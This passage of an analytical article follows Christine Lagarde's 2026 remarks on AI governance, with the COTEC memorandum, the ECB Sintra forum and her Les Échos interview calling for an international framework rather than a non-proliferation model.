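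The memorandum signed that day had even less to do with arms control. Mattarella said that the presidents of the three COTEC foundations signed what Il Sole 24 Ore called a "trilateral memorandum on AI", although Lusa reported that the leaders of the three countries had signed it. The programme, COTEC Europe's *Rethinking work in the age of AI*, lists it as the foundations' own document, so it could not commit Italy, Spain or Portugal to any rule about AI.

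Its purpose was investment. The Portuguese foundation had proposed a "Mediterranean-Atlantic platform" for deep tech, meaning businesses built on advanced science and engineering. The Portugal Post's *Portugal Faces AI Reckoning* (2026) describes a fund that would pool money from public investment bodies in the three countries and put it into other funds to support work on quantum computing, new materials, biotechnology and AI infrastructure. The newspaper took Lagarde's presence at the signing as evidence that Brussels was serious about the plan. But according to the programme, she was due to speak on the same stage a few minutes later.

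### The central bankers at Sintra

Lagarde's best opportunity to win support was the ECB's annual forum in Sintra, near Lisbon, which many of the world's leading central bankers attended from 29 June to 1 July. AI came up in nearly every discussion, according to Reuters' *AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026), but neither Reuters nor The Next Web reports that anyone there took up the nuclear model.

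Most of the dangers they discussed would arise inside the financial system, and stopping the spread of dangerous models would not prevent them. Itay Goldstein, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, warned that trading algorithms could learn to manipulate prices together, creating bubbles that end in crashes. Tobias Adrian of the IMF worried that supervisors might be unable to find out why an AI agent had approved a loan. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, recalled that investors suffered the dot-com crash even though the internet turned out better than anyone had imagined.

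Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England made the most detailed case for international cooperation. She said new AI capabilities can cause trouble across borders because countries rely on the same technology, global banks and market infrastructure. Governments had created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) only after the global financial crisis, and Breeden wanted cooperation on AI in place before the next crisis. She named the FSB and the G7 as places to build it, and suggested that central banks draw on the model testing done by AI security institutes.

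Breeden also raised a problem that non-proliferation is supposed to solve. She asked what would happen if the next technological surprise put the latest capabilities in "bad actors' hands", and said to plan for it. She quoted the cybersecurity chiefs of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, who had said that the timeline was months, not years. Countries could hardly have a treaty ready in that time.

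Breeden was more interested in how banks would recover. Deposit insurance lets customers get their money when a bank fails financially, and she asked whether a cyberattack called for something similar. One possibility was a system that lets one bank take over another's basic functions during a disruption, and she cited a Ukrainian programme launched in 2022 as an example. Another was to require the most important firms to keep completely separate backup systems, or to be able to rebuild their main systems quickly from bare machines. She also wanted to strengthen resilience through domestic AI capabilities, but a strict non-proliferation regime might restrict those capabilities.

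Lagarde does not seem to have repeated the comparison after Venice. Bonini (2026) reported her opening speech, *Back to basics in an uncertain environment* (Lagarde, 2026), as a defence of the ECB's record and a call for reforms that might spare the bank from having to change interest rates. In a later panel she said that Europe and the United States were "sort of hostage to each other" in making progress on AI. The Next Web called this a rare admission of dependence, although she had spoken of Europe's "profound vulnerability" two weeks earlier.

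The phrase implied that each side depended on the other, which fits the figures she had given in Bologna. Mutual dependence would give Europe something to bargain with, but the bargain would be between allies over access and markets, and it would not need the nuclear treaties as a model.

### From non-proliferation to "an international framework"

The best evidence of what Lagarde wanted after Venice is her interview with the French business newspaper Les Échos on 24 June, a week after the speech. The ECB published the English text on 2 July, so her wording is not in doubt, unlike her wording in Venice. In the ECB's *Interview with Les Échos* (2026), she says banks are well capitalised and there is "no known risk of significant financial instability". Asked whether people are overlooking any risk, she names AI, because it is advancing very quickly and nobody has yet found adequate defences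 or the money to pay for them. She was warning about a future crisis, as she had in Venice.

The journalists then asked Lagarde about the American restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which were still in force that day. She replied that those who could test such tools gained a competitive advantage and could protect themselves better. "We need an international framework," she said, "because one party's vulnerability ultimately becomes everyone's vulnerability." She didn't mention nuclear weapons, although the question gave her an obvious opening to bring up non-proliferation.

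Her reasoning differs from the reasoning behind non-proliferation because the danger she described comes from those who lack the tools to defend themselves. If trouble at a poorly protected bank in Lisbon can spread to New York, people in New York have a reason to want that bank to have the best model for finding flaws. Adrian reasoned similarly in Sintra when he said that the most outrageous attacks often hit the weakest link. An agreement based on this reasoning could still try to keep the models from attackers, but it would also have to give defenders wider access.

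In another part of the interview, Lagarde proposed building a European alternative to reduce dependence. She defended the digital euro, a planned electronic form of central bank money, partly because no foreign power could take it away from people. She cited Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who could no longer use cards from foreign companies after the United States sanctioned him.

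She took the same approach to AI in August, when she spoke to business leaders in Geneva. She said the EU has about 6% of the world's population but 15% of its researchers, and that euro area firms expected to put around 9% of their investment this year into AI. According to Euronews, she blamed Europe's fragmented markets for keeping companies small and slowing the spread of AI. To fix this, she wanted integrated capital markets and an optional EU-wide legal form for companies.

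In September Lagarde again argued for European AI, and on 1 October she called in general terms for global cooperation on AI. Reports of these statements do not include the nuclear comparison. She seems to have dropped non-proliferation as a model, though she may have meant it only as a passing illustration. She is not known to have withdrawn the comparison or explained why she stopped using it.
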